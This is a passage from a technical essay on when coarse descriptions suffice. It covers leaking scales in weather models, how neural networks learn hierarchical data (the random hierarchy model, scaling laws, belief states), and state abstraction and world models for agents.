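Prediction from a coarse description also fails when a system amplifies small differences into large ones. Cells copy their DNA and use it to build proteins, so a change to a single molecule in a fertilised egg can affect the whole body. In sickle-cell disease, a one-letter change in the gene for part of haemoglobin makes the protein clump together, which bends red blood cells out of shape. Nobody could predict this from the average composition of the person's DNA. Many machines are designed to amplify. A Geiger counter, for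 example, turns the decay of one atom into a click that a person can hear and act on.

Finally, prediction can fail when someone deliberately searches for an exception. Averages work because the details are usually typical, but a search can find extremely untypical ones. Vonich and Hakim mention attacks on image classifiers in which changing a single pixel changes the label given to the picture. Programmers can normally ignore the electronics beneath their software, but attackers have found that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in adjacent rows. This would almost never happen by accident, so a long record of normal use is poor evidence that a level is safe from someone trying to break it.

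Vonich and Hakim thought their own adjusted starting states were unlikely to be tricks of this kind, partly because the average adjustment formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. Their later results make that conclusion less certain.

### How to tell that a level is leaking

The most direct test is to run a detailed simulation twice, with the same coarse starting state but different fine detail, and see whether the coarse results diverge. If they do, the next question is whether the divergence comes from the fine detail or from ordinary chaos at the coarse level. Selz and Craig's experiments offer several ways to distinguish the two. The table compares ICON with the AI models that had little numerical noise.

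| What to check after a tiny change | ICON, where small scales leak | AI models with little noise |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight decrease |
| Where the differences grow | Where it is raining | Where ordinary forecast errors grow |
| Correlation with the pattern of ordinary forecast errors | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 |
| Size of the features that differ most at 12 hours | Close to the smallest the model can represent | Larger than at the start |
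| Share of growth due to air spreading out or converging, as it does around storms | More than 50% | 30–40% |
| Effect of making the initial change smaller still | Forecasts stop improving at 12–13 days | Forecasts keep improving |

The last row is the most useful outside meteorology, because it doesn't depend on anything about rain or wind. Selz and Craig turn it into a number. Let $m_0$ be how much longer a forecast lasts for each given cut in the initial error while that error is large, and let $m_1$ be the same gain once the error is very small. Then

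$$\text{limit index} = 1 - \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

When the index is near 0, better measurements keep improving predictions at the same rate, as in ordinary chaos. They no longer help when the index is near 1, which happens when errors spread rapidly from smaller scales.

Testing a single model can mislead in either direction. Someone who tested only Pangu-Weather, which has an index near 0, would conclude that the atmosphere has no predictability limit, because a coarse model can't show the effects of scales it doesn't represent. Noise can lead to the opposite mistake, as it did with GraphCast, whose index was close to 1. Running the model on different hardware is an easy way to check for noise. It also helps to check where the differences between runs stop growing. Real differences at a given scale should level off at about twice the normal energy there, but the noise in the AI models levelled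 off at less than a tenth of that.

Often the modeller has no detailed simulation to compare with, only a record of the coarse level. Memory in that record suggests a leak, as in the altered three-state example, though a lack of memory doesn't rule one out. Unusually bad forecasts are also worth examining. Meteorologists have linked some of theirs to heavy storms over North America a few days earlier, and to tropical cyclones moving out of the tropics. If the failures keep following the same kind of small-scale event, the modeller has a good idea of which detail to add.

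## How do neural networks use hierarchical structure in their data?

An AI weather model learns to forecast from past weather, without anyone giving it the equations of fluid flow. Whether such learning can work depends on the data as well as the learner. Suppose a task has eight possible inputs, the right answer to each is 0 or 1, and a learner has seen five of the answers. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to fill in the other three, and each unseen input has the answer 0 in four of these and 1 in the other four. If all eight are equally likely, every learner will guess right half the time on average. David Wolpert proved a general version of this, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in 1996. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats any other on inputs it hasn't seen.

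Real learners often do far better than chance, so the targets they face can't be typical of the targets in Wolpert's average. The essay *Why does generalization work?* makes the same point informally, that nobody can generalise from one part of a random jumble of points to the rest. But this supports only the weakest of the three claims in the first section, that the world has some regularity. The theorem doesn't show that the regularity comes in levels. It also doesn't show that all learners are equally good in practice, because nearly all the targets in Wolpert's average have no pattern, and some learners can be much better than others on the rare ones that do.

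### Why composition saves so many examples

A smooth target can still be very hard to learn if it has many inputs. A learner that predicts new cases from similar old ones needs examples that are close together, but in $d$ dimensions the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$, where $P$ is the number of examples. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples in one dimension and $2^{50}$ times as many, or about $10^{15}$, in 50 dimensions. This is the *curse of dimensionality*. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) cites an estimate that the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million, vary in around 50 dimensions. Ten million examples would be far too few to learn a generic task in that many dimensions, yet networks learned to classify the images.

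One way out is for the target to be a *composition*, meaning a function of many inputs that is built from functions of a few. Take a function of eight inputs with ten possible values each. A table of its values has $10^8$ entries. But suppose the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on:

$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\; h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

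If the intermediate results also have ten possible values, seven tables of 100 entries each are enough, or 700 in all. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues proved a similar result for smooth functions and neural networks, which they reviewed in 2017. The number of units needed to guarantee a given accuracy may grow exponentially with the number of inputs in a shallow network, but it grows only linearly in a deep network whose connections match the tree. This result covers the size of the network, but not how many examples it needs or whether training will find the right settings.

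### What physics contributes

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) tried to explain why real targets would be this simple by pointing to four features of physics: energy functions of low degree, locality, symmetry and hierarchical generation. The row of spins from the section on physics shows how much the first three can simplify a target. Suppose there are 1,000 spins, each up or down, and a learner has to find the probability of every arrangement. The probability depends on the arrangement's energy, and each row of the table adds an assumption about that energy.

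| Assumption added | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| None | About $10^{301}$ |
| Energy depends only on single spins and pairs (low degree) | 500,500 |
| Only neighbouring spins interact (locality) | 1,999 |
| The same rule applies all along the row (symmetry) | 2 |

Hierarchically generated data come from a sequence of simple steps, which a deep network can undo one at a time. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also gave an example in which a network needs far more units to do everything in one step. To multiply $n$ numbers to any desired accuracy, a network of the kind they studied needs $2^n$ units if it has one hidden layer, but only about $4n$ if it can multiply them in stages. For 20 numbers, that is about a million units compared with about 80.

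The argument is most convincing for data that physical laws describe directly. It is weaker for a label such as "cat", because no known energy function describes cats. A system that is simple at a fine level also isn't guaranteed to be simple at a coarse one. For example, removing spins from a two-dimensional grid creates new couplings among those that remain.

### A grammar with known levels

It is hard to tell how much a network gains from hierarchy in photographs, because nobody knows exactly what the hierarchy is. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues therefore created artificial tasks with known levels, which they called the *random hierarchy model*. Each input starts as a class label, which expands into a few high-level features, each of which expands into lower-level ones, much as a picture of a person might expand into a face and a body, and the face into eyes and a mouth. The network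 sees only the features at the bottom and has to work out the label. Five numbers describe a task:

- $n_c$, the number of classes
- $L$, the number of times the label expands
- $s$, the number of parts in each expansion
- $m$, the number of alternative expansions for each symbol, which are *synonyms* of one another
- $v$, the number of symbols available at each level

The input therefore has $d = s^L$ features. The rules are random but fixed throughout the task. No two symbols share an expansion, so every input has exactly one correct label.

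In one small case with $n_c = L = s = m = 2$ and $v = 3$, class 1 expands into PP or QQ, and class 2 into QR or RQ. Then P becomes ab or ca, Q becomes bb or ac, and R becomes cc or ba. These rules produce 16 four-letter strings, such as abca in class 1 and bbcc in class 2. A learner that sees only the strings and their classes can count how often each opening pair occurs in each class.

| First two letters | Strings in class 1 | Strings in class 2 | Hidden symbol |
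|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 0 | P |
| ca | 2 | 0 | P |
| bb | 2 | 2 | Q |
| ac | 2 | 2 | Q |
| cc | 0 | 2 | R |
| ba | 0 | 2 | R |

The synonyms ab and ca have different letters in each position, but their counts match. A learner can group pairs with matching counts and replace each group with one symbol, which turns a problem about four letters into one about two symbols. It can then classify caca without having seen it, because caca has the same hidden symbols as abab.

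With more levels, the same procedure can be repeated. The question is how many examples it takes before the counts are reliable. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues estimated this by comparing the real differences between classes with the random variation in a sample of $P$ examples:

$$\text{signal} \sim \sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}} \qquad \text{noise} \sim \sqrt{\frac{n_c\,m\,v}{P}}$$

The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, so each extra level multiplies this number of examples by $m$. The extra level gives each class $m$ times as many ways to produce any particular group of low-level features, which makes the differences between classes smaller.

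In the experiments, deep networks needed about this many examples. With two parts per expansion, three levels, and eight each of classes, synonyms and symbols, the formula gives 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. With a fourth level, it gives 32,768 examples out of about $3 \times 10^{14}$ possible inputs. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, but they were tested only on data with two levels.

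Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested whether the deep networks had learned the synonyms by swapping groups of features for their synonyms, which doesn't affect the label, and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. When a network had trained on too few examples, a swap changed the activity about as much as a completely different input did. Once it had enough examples to solve the task, swapping the lowest-level synonyms barely changed the activity from the second layer onward, and swapping those one level up barely changed it from the third.

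Hierarchy alone isn't enough for this. In another version of the task, the rules made every low-level group equally common in every class. The data was still hierarchical, but a deep network with the right architecture did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's suggestion that a learner needs simple regularities to lead it to more complex ones. Depth alone wasn't enough either, because deep networks also failed when training barely changed their internal features.

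Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network can learn these grammars from roughly $m^L$ examples if it trains one layer at a time. They build the correct group size $s$ into the network, but it has to learn the rules. Nobody has yet proved that shallow networks need exponentially more examples.

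### Does real text work this way?

Language seems like a natural place to look for hierarchy, since letters make up words and words make up sentences. But real sentences don't have the perfectly regular tree structure of the random hierarchy model.

In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested how well a balanced tree captures the structure of text. They built language models that combine neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) into larger and larger units, and trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. With up to about eight tokens of context, these models predicted the next token about as well as possible. With longer contexts, up to 32 tokens, they did worse than deep transformers, the type of network used in most language models. This suggests that a balanced tree captures short stretches of text better than longer ones, though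 Das and colleagues note that better training methods might close the gap.

A different approach is to measure the text itself and predict how quickly a network will learn it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two measurements. One is how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as the context gets longer. If $H_n$ is the uncertainty that remains after $n$ tokens of context, it approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, which goes as $n^{-\beta}$. The argument then resembles the one for synonyms:

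1. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random variation hides any correlation weaker than about $P^{-1/2}$.
2. The longest distance at which a correlation is still detectable is therefore $n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining avoidable error is about $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, or $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

| | TinyStories | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
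|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Cut in avoidable error from ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers whose learning curves closely match the predictions. If the theory is right, more data helps mainly by letting a network use context from further back. They tested this only for contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, but the largest commercial models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

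The match is only indirect evidence for hierarchy. Hierarchical grammars produce both kinds of gradual decay, but the derivation works whatever causes the decay. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues also mention work by Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), in which a network's error followed a power law even though its data, random walks on graphs, had no power law built in. Some learners can also learn faster than predicted. In a 2025 study of simple hierarchical languages, transformers learned at about the expected rate, but convolutional networks could do better because they apply the same rule at every position.

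### Higher levels as a substitute for memory

Hierarchy can also reduce the memory needed to write a text. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) study artificial languages in which a symbol at the top of a tree is copied, with noise, from each level to the next. The symbols at the bottom make up the text. One of their trees branches three ways at each of eight levels, so a text has 6,561 symbols.

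A model that sees only the most recent part of the text can make each passage look right while the text as a whole goes wrong. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that avoiding this requires the visible part to grow in proportion to the text. But a model with a working memory can produce the language exactly, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It needs to track its place in the tree and the current symbol at each level above it, because once those are known, the earlier text provides no further information about what comes next. Transformers that recorded this information as they wrote matched the true language with contexts far shorter than the text.

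A bounded agent similarly has to rely on a few coarse facts. But the training data in these experiments included the notes, so the models didn't have to discover which facts to keep.

### What a trained predictor keeps track of

A network that predicts well may have learned something about the hidden process behind its data, or it may have found a shortcut. For example, a process might produce a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1 can't be sure whether it is the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the chance that the random digit comes next is 2/3. If another 1 follows, the second 1 must be the random digit, and the next digit must be 0. At each moment, the observer's probabilities for the process's hidden states make up a *belief state*, which is closely related to the causal states described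 earlier. This process has three hidden states, so each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside small transformers. They trained a transformer to predict the next token from a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct belief states, and the map reproduced the fractal. It also worked on the 80 per cent of inputs that they hadn't used to fit it, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

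In another process, two random digits come before a third that depends on both, so different belief states can give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for later ones. The transformer represented many of these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-digit forecasts much less well (0.31). The network had kept information about digits beyond the next one, although it was trained only to predict the next digit.

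Both processes have only a few hidden states and no nested levels. In a 2026 follow-up, Shai and colleagues combined several hidden processes and found that the transformer tracked each one separately (summarised in Jerpelea, 2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*). This can save a lot of space. Tracking five independent processes with three states each takes only ten numbers if they are tracked separately, but a full set of probabilities for their 243 joint states takes 242.

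Jerpelea's own experiment uses more realistic text. A language model wrote ordinary passages while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. The states were arranged in a ring, and the variable always moved to a neighbouring state. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the text alone. A simple readout of its activity identified the current state 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The eight states also had a ring-shaped arrangement inside the smaller model. This arrangement explained only 38 per cent of the variation between the states, but the true ordering fitted best out of 2,520 possible ones.

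There is much less evidence from large models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such patterns in which only one candidate passed both predictive and causal tests.

A neural network can also predict well without learning the deepest rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict them accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force with one short formula, but the formulas that best fitted the model's answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

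People could also describe orbits before they could explain them. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict where a planet would be, and they came decades before Newton's law of gravity. The transformer may likewise have learned regularities that work for positions without learning a general account of forces. This is an example of using an encapsulated regularity, and it also shows the limits of relying on one, because what the model learned about positions helped little when the task changed to forces.

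### How much structure can a limited learner find?

Newton's law is short, but working out its consequences can take a lot of computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure that takes this cost into account. Suppose a learner can only use programs that run within some time limit $T$. Among these, find the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict:

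$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\; \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term is the randomness that remains for that learner. The output of a good cipher, for example, has almost no epiplexity for a learner that can't break it.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough method is to plot a network's error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. A network whose error keeps falling for a long time has absorbed much more than one whose error hardly falls, or falls at once and then stops. A more rigorous method usually gives an estimate several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same way.

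With the same amount of computation, ordinary web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small photographs. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail about individual pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, not whether that structure is layered or useful. A long list of unrelated facts would also score highly if the facts came up often enough to be worth learning.

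Their experiments with cellular automata are more informative about levels. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead under three rules. Rule 15 makes simple repeating patterns, and the networks learned it quickly, with little epiplexity. The networks did no better than chance on Rule 30, which also had almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving structures that collide, and it had by far the most epiplexity. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse summary for Rule 54 but not for Rule 30. Three rules are too few to establish a general link between a rule's epiplexity and whether a coarse summary can be found for it.

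Finzi and colleagues then gave networks increasing amounts of computation to learn rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others worked through the steps in between. With less computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. These networks had probably learned about the moving structures and their collisions, though the researchers inferred this instead of observing it inside the networks. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, because a learner with enough computation to run every step needs only the short rule for individual cells. Finzi and colleagues expect this reversal to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation normally lets a learner find more structure.

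## Which details can an artificial agent discard and still act well?

The networks in the last section had to predict their data. An agent has to choose actions, so it can also ignore details it could have predicted if they don't affect its choices.

The standard setting for studying this question is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent is in some state at each step and picks an action. The state and action together determine its reward and the probability of each next state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, counting a reward $t$ steps away as $\gamma^t$ times its size, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

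The *action value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on.

### When can two states count as one?

*State abstraction* means treating different states as one for the purpose of choosing actions. The strictest common test for it is *bisimulation*. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ can merge if, for every action $a$ and every merged class of states $C$,

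$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(C \mid s_1,a) = P(C \mid s_2,a)$$

This is Kemeny and Snell's test applied to each action separately, with rewards added. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes. Two views can count as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs.

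A looser test merges two states if every action has the same action value in both. The states may lead to different places, as long as those places are equally good.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building with two corridors and two rooms, and can only turn left or right. Each room has a hatch on one side, and the robot earns one point for pushing a parcel through it. After any turn in a room, the robot starts again with a new parcel in a random corridor. The action values below are for $\gamma = 0.9$.

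| State | Turning left | Turning right | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | Leads to the kitchen | Leads to the library | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| South corridor | Leads to the library | Leads to the kitchen | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Kitchen | Delivers the parcel | Misses the hatch | 5.26 | 4.26 |
| Library | Misses the hatch | Delivers the parcel | 4.26 | 5.26 |

The two corridors have the same action values, so the looser test merges them. This is safe because the robot can deliver its parcel in either room. If only deliveries to the kitchen count, a robot that can tell the corridors apart still delivers every parcel, but one that has merged them reaches the kitchen only half the time, whichever way it turns, and earns half as much reward.

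Bisimulation would have kept the corridors separate, because turning left leads to different rooms and a different turn is rewarded in each room. But it doesn't protect against every change of goal. If both hatches were on the left, the rooms would be equivalent under the original goal, and therefore so would the corridors. The robot would merge each pair and be just as lost when only the kitchen counted.

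Part of the trouble is how the actions are labelled. If the robot chose between "go to the kitchen" and "go to the library", it could merge the corridors under either goal. The part of the robot that steers would still need to distinguish the corridors, but the part that picks a destination wouldn't. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives walking as a real example, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and vice versa.

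*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) proves a related result for *skills*, which are sequences of actions that an agent treats as one. Joining skills into longer ones never requires a finer description of the state and can allow a coarser one. In their navigation experiments, the planner needed less information as the skills got longer, because it could ignore details of the simulated body.

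### How much does an approximate merger cost?

Two situations in a real environment are almost never exactly equivalent. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the damage from merging states that are only similar. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent merges states only if their action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. If it then follows the best policy for the merged problem, its expected total reward falls short of the true optimum by at most

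$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The discount factor matters so much because errors add up twice. The sum $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps the agent takes into account. Merging can introduce an error of $\varepsilon$ at each of those steps, so an action value in the merged problem can be wrong by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, and so choose an action that is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best. It can make a mistake of this size at every step, so the total loss can reach $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

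With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limits are as follows.

| Discount factor | Steps that matter | Largest possible total reward | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | About 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000, so no guarantee |

An agent that looks ten times as far ahead needs action values that match ten times as closely to keep the same guarantee, measured as a share of the possible reward. Michel and Siegle's limit for forecasts had the same consequence.

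In practice, an agent doesn't know the best action values until it has solved the task. It could instead merge states that have similar rewards and transitions, which it can estimate from experience. But the limit Abel and colleagues prove for that method contains $(1-\gamma)^3$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^2$ and grows with the number of states.

Rosas suggests starting with a very coarse description and refining it during learning. The error in the agent's estimates of value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two errors, one from not having finished learning the coarse problem and one from the coarseness itself. Once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the error from coarseness, more practice at that resolution helps little, so the agent should add detail. Rosas compares this to infants, who seem to work on staying upright before they refine how they walk.

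### What should a learned world model predict?

So far the agent has been given the states, but a robot with a camera gets only images. One way to learn a world model from them is to train a network to predict every pixel of the next image.

Suppose a video game has a screen of 10,000 pixels, where the ball covers 4 pixels and flickering leaves cover 5,000. If training counts squared errors equally across the screen, leaving out a white ball against a black background adds 4 to the total error. Reducing the squared error by 0.001 on each leaf pixel removes 5. A network without enough capacity for both would get a lower error by modelling the leaves and leaving out the ball. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem with textures and lighting. However, every image provides thousands of numbers to learn from, which *QQWorld* (2026) counts as an advantage of predicting pixels.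 A reward, by comparison, may arrive only once in a whole game.

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned to predict rewards, values and promising moves without reconstructing images. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given a model of the rules. A model like this can discard anything that doesn't affect the rewards it trained on, which makes it efficient but leaves it open to the problem with the corridors if the goal changes.

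The *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts a learned summary of the next observation. An encoder $E$ turns each observation $o$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ uses this list and the action to predict the next one. In the version that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses, training minimises

$$\big\| P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \big\|^2 + \lambda\,R(E)$$

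If the encoder gave every observation the same summary, the predictor would never be wrong, but the summary would be useless. This is the trivial kind of closure described earlier. The second term, $R(E)$, is needed to penalise this solution and force the summaries to vary.

The encoder can leave out flickering leaves because they are hard to predict. But predictable details aren't always useful. A wall clock could take up space in the summary because it is easy to predict, while something important could be left out because it is erratic. *LeWAM* (2026) addresses this by training one encoder to predict both the next summary and the right actions.

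### Does leaving out the pixels help?

The best-known large model of this type is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025). According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), it needed only a modest amount of robot data after its main training to plan movements for tasks it hadn't practised. *UniJEPA* (2026) gives its planning success rate as 71.2 per cent. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the robot version took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generated pixels under similar conditions. The same survey reports that UWM-JEPA, which is designed for partly hidden scenes, scored 0.77 for accuracy when simulating five steps ahead, compared with 0.53 for another JEPA of the same size.

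Agents that reconstruct images can do very well. The Dreamer agents compress each observation into a compact state, learn to reconstruct the observation from it, and practise by imagining sequences of these states. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic World Modeling* that such imagined practice can match or beat methods without a world model on Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap released in 2025, learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings of people playing. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in only a small share of attempts.

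These systems differ in their data, size and tasks, so their results don't isolate the effect of predicting pixels. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which two models steered a point around a plane. Both had the same core network, but one predicted the future observation and the other predicted a summary of it. They did about equally well on short, easy tasks, so any advantage from predicting summaries has to come from harder or noisier tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* also cites a study which found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes a video model's internal states informative about actions.

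There is good evidence that planning with summaries saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that learning to redraw images ruins a model. Dreamer, which learns to redraw images, is a strong counterexample. It predicts the future in compact states, so it too depends on a coarse description when it looks ahead. Redrawing images also lets a person inspect the model's predictions, whereas a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

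### How small can a simulated world be?

People can also use a world model to test an agent before releasing it. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far a simulated world can be simplified without any agent inside it, however intelligent, being able to notice. Simulating the quantum physics of the whole planet to test a simple robot would be impossible, and almost none of the detail would affect the robot. The simulation only needs to give the correct probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. *AI in a vat* calls these probabilities the *interface*.

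Many world models produce the same interface. The most wasteful one stores everything that has happened, and Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the Borges character who couldn't forget. Merging bisimilar states shrinks a model without changing the interface, but it doesn't always produce the smallest possible model.

Suppose a box stores two bits. An agent can write any pair of bits into it and read either bit, but reading one replaces both with random bits. The number of states needed to model the box depends on the kind of model.

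| Kind of model | States | What the states are |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 5 | 00, 01, 10, 11 and "scrambled" |
| Ordinary | 4 | 00, 01, 10 and 11 |
| Negative weights allowed | 3 | 00, 01 and 10 |

No two pairs of bits behave alike, so bisimulation can't merge any of the four. But 11 behaves like 01 plus 10 minus 00. The chance of reading a 1 is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ from its first bit and $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ from its second. A model can therefore leave out 11 if it allows weights of 1, 1 and −1 in place of ordinary probabilities. Rosas and colleagues explain that a finite model of this kind can always be reduced to the fewest states. However, nobody can interpret a state with a probability of −1, or run the model by drawing states at random.

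The predictive model is larger because it tracks only what an agent could work out from its own history. Once the agent has read a bit, it can't tell from its history which pair the box now holds, so the model needs a separate state for "scrambled". The general version is the *ε-transducer*, which extends the ε-machine to agents that act. It groups histories that give the same forecasts for every possible sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues show that this is the smallest predictive model of any interface. They recommend it for studying what an agent could learn, but suggest a different kind of model, one that can run backwards, for finding out what led to a bad outcome.

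An ε-transducer has to cover every sequence of actions, including those a particular agent would never try. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show how much this can matter using an environment that contains one hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with the result of a coin toss, another leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit.

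If readings are right 80 per cent of the time, one reading makes the agent 80 per cent sure of the bit. A second that agrees makes it 94 per cent sure, and a third 98.5 per cent. Each further agreeing reading raises its confidence again, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But a simple controller that leaves the bit alone once or twice and then replaces it never gets more than three readings of the same bit, and five states are enough to describe the controller and environment together. A model of the environment under this controller needs the same five, plus one for any action that the controller never takes at that point.

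This saving disappears if the agent changes its habits. If the controller began leaving the bit alone ten times in a row, the small model could not forecast most of those steps. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's experience may describe the agent and environment together, rather than how the environment would respond to other behaviour.

### What does a capable agent have to know?

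An agent with one fixed goal can discard much more detail than an agent with many goals. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal model, because it can observe the world directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have such a model if it is good at a wide enough range of long tasks.

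The proof recovers a model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with some fixed probability, and that the agent has a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can start by turning left, and then succeed if at most 30 of its next 100 pushes open the door, or start by turning right, and succeed if more than 30 do. The agent can't change the odds, so a competent agent has to choose the turn that is more likely to succeed. Repeating this with numbers other than 30 shows where its choice switches, which roughly gives the probability of the door opening that its choices imply.

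The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. Let $n$ be the largest number of subgoals in a row that the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

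For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, this gives the following limits on the error.

| Subgoals in a row | Error for an event with probability 0.5 | Error for an event with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |

An agent that can handle 100 subgoals must know the probabilities of common events fairly well. But its error in estimating a rare event's probability can be larger than that probability, so it might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its actions doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

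They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version that requires only good average performance. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan.

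The theorem also doesn't require the agent to model the microstate. Its probabilities are for transitions between the states that the goals are about. If the goals are about whether a pile of marbles reaches the door, the agent has to know how its actions move the pile, but not where each marble will go. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, but only for goals about the hidden states. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

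A bounded agent can't store the transition probabilities for every microstate, so it can't be good at achieving arbitrary goals about microstates. It can be good at achieving a wide range of goals only if those goals concern states whose transitions are simple enough for it to learn.

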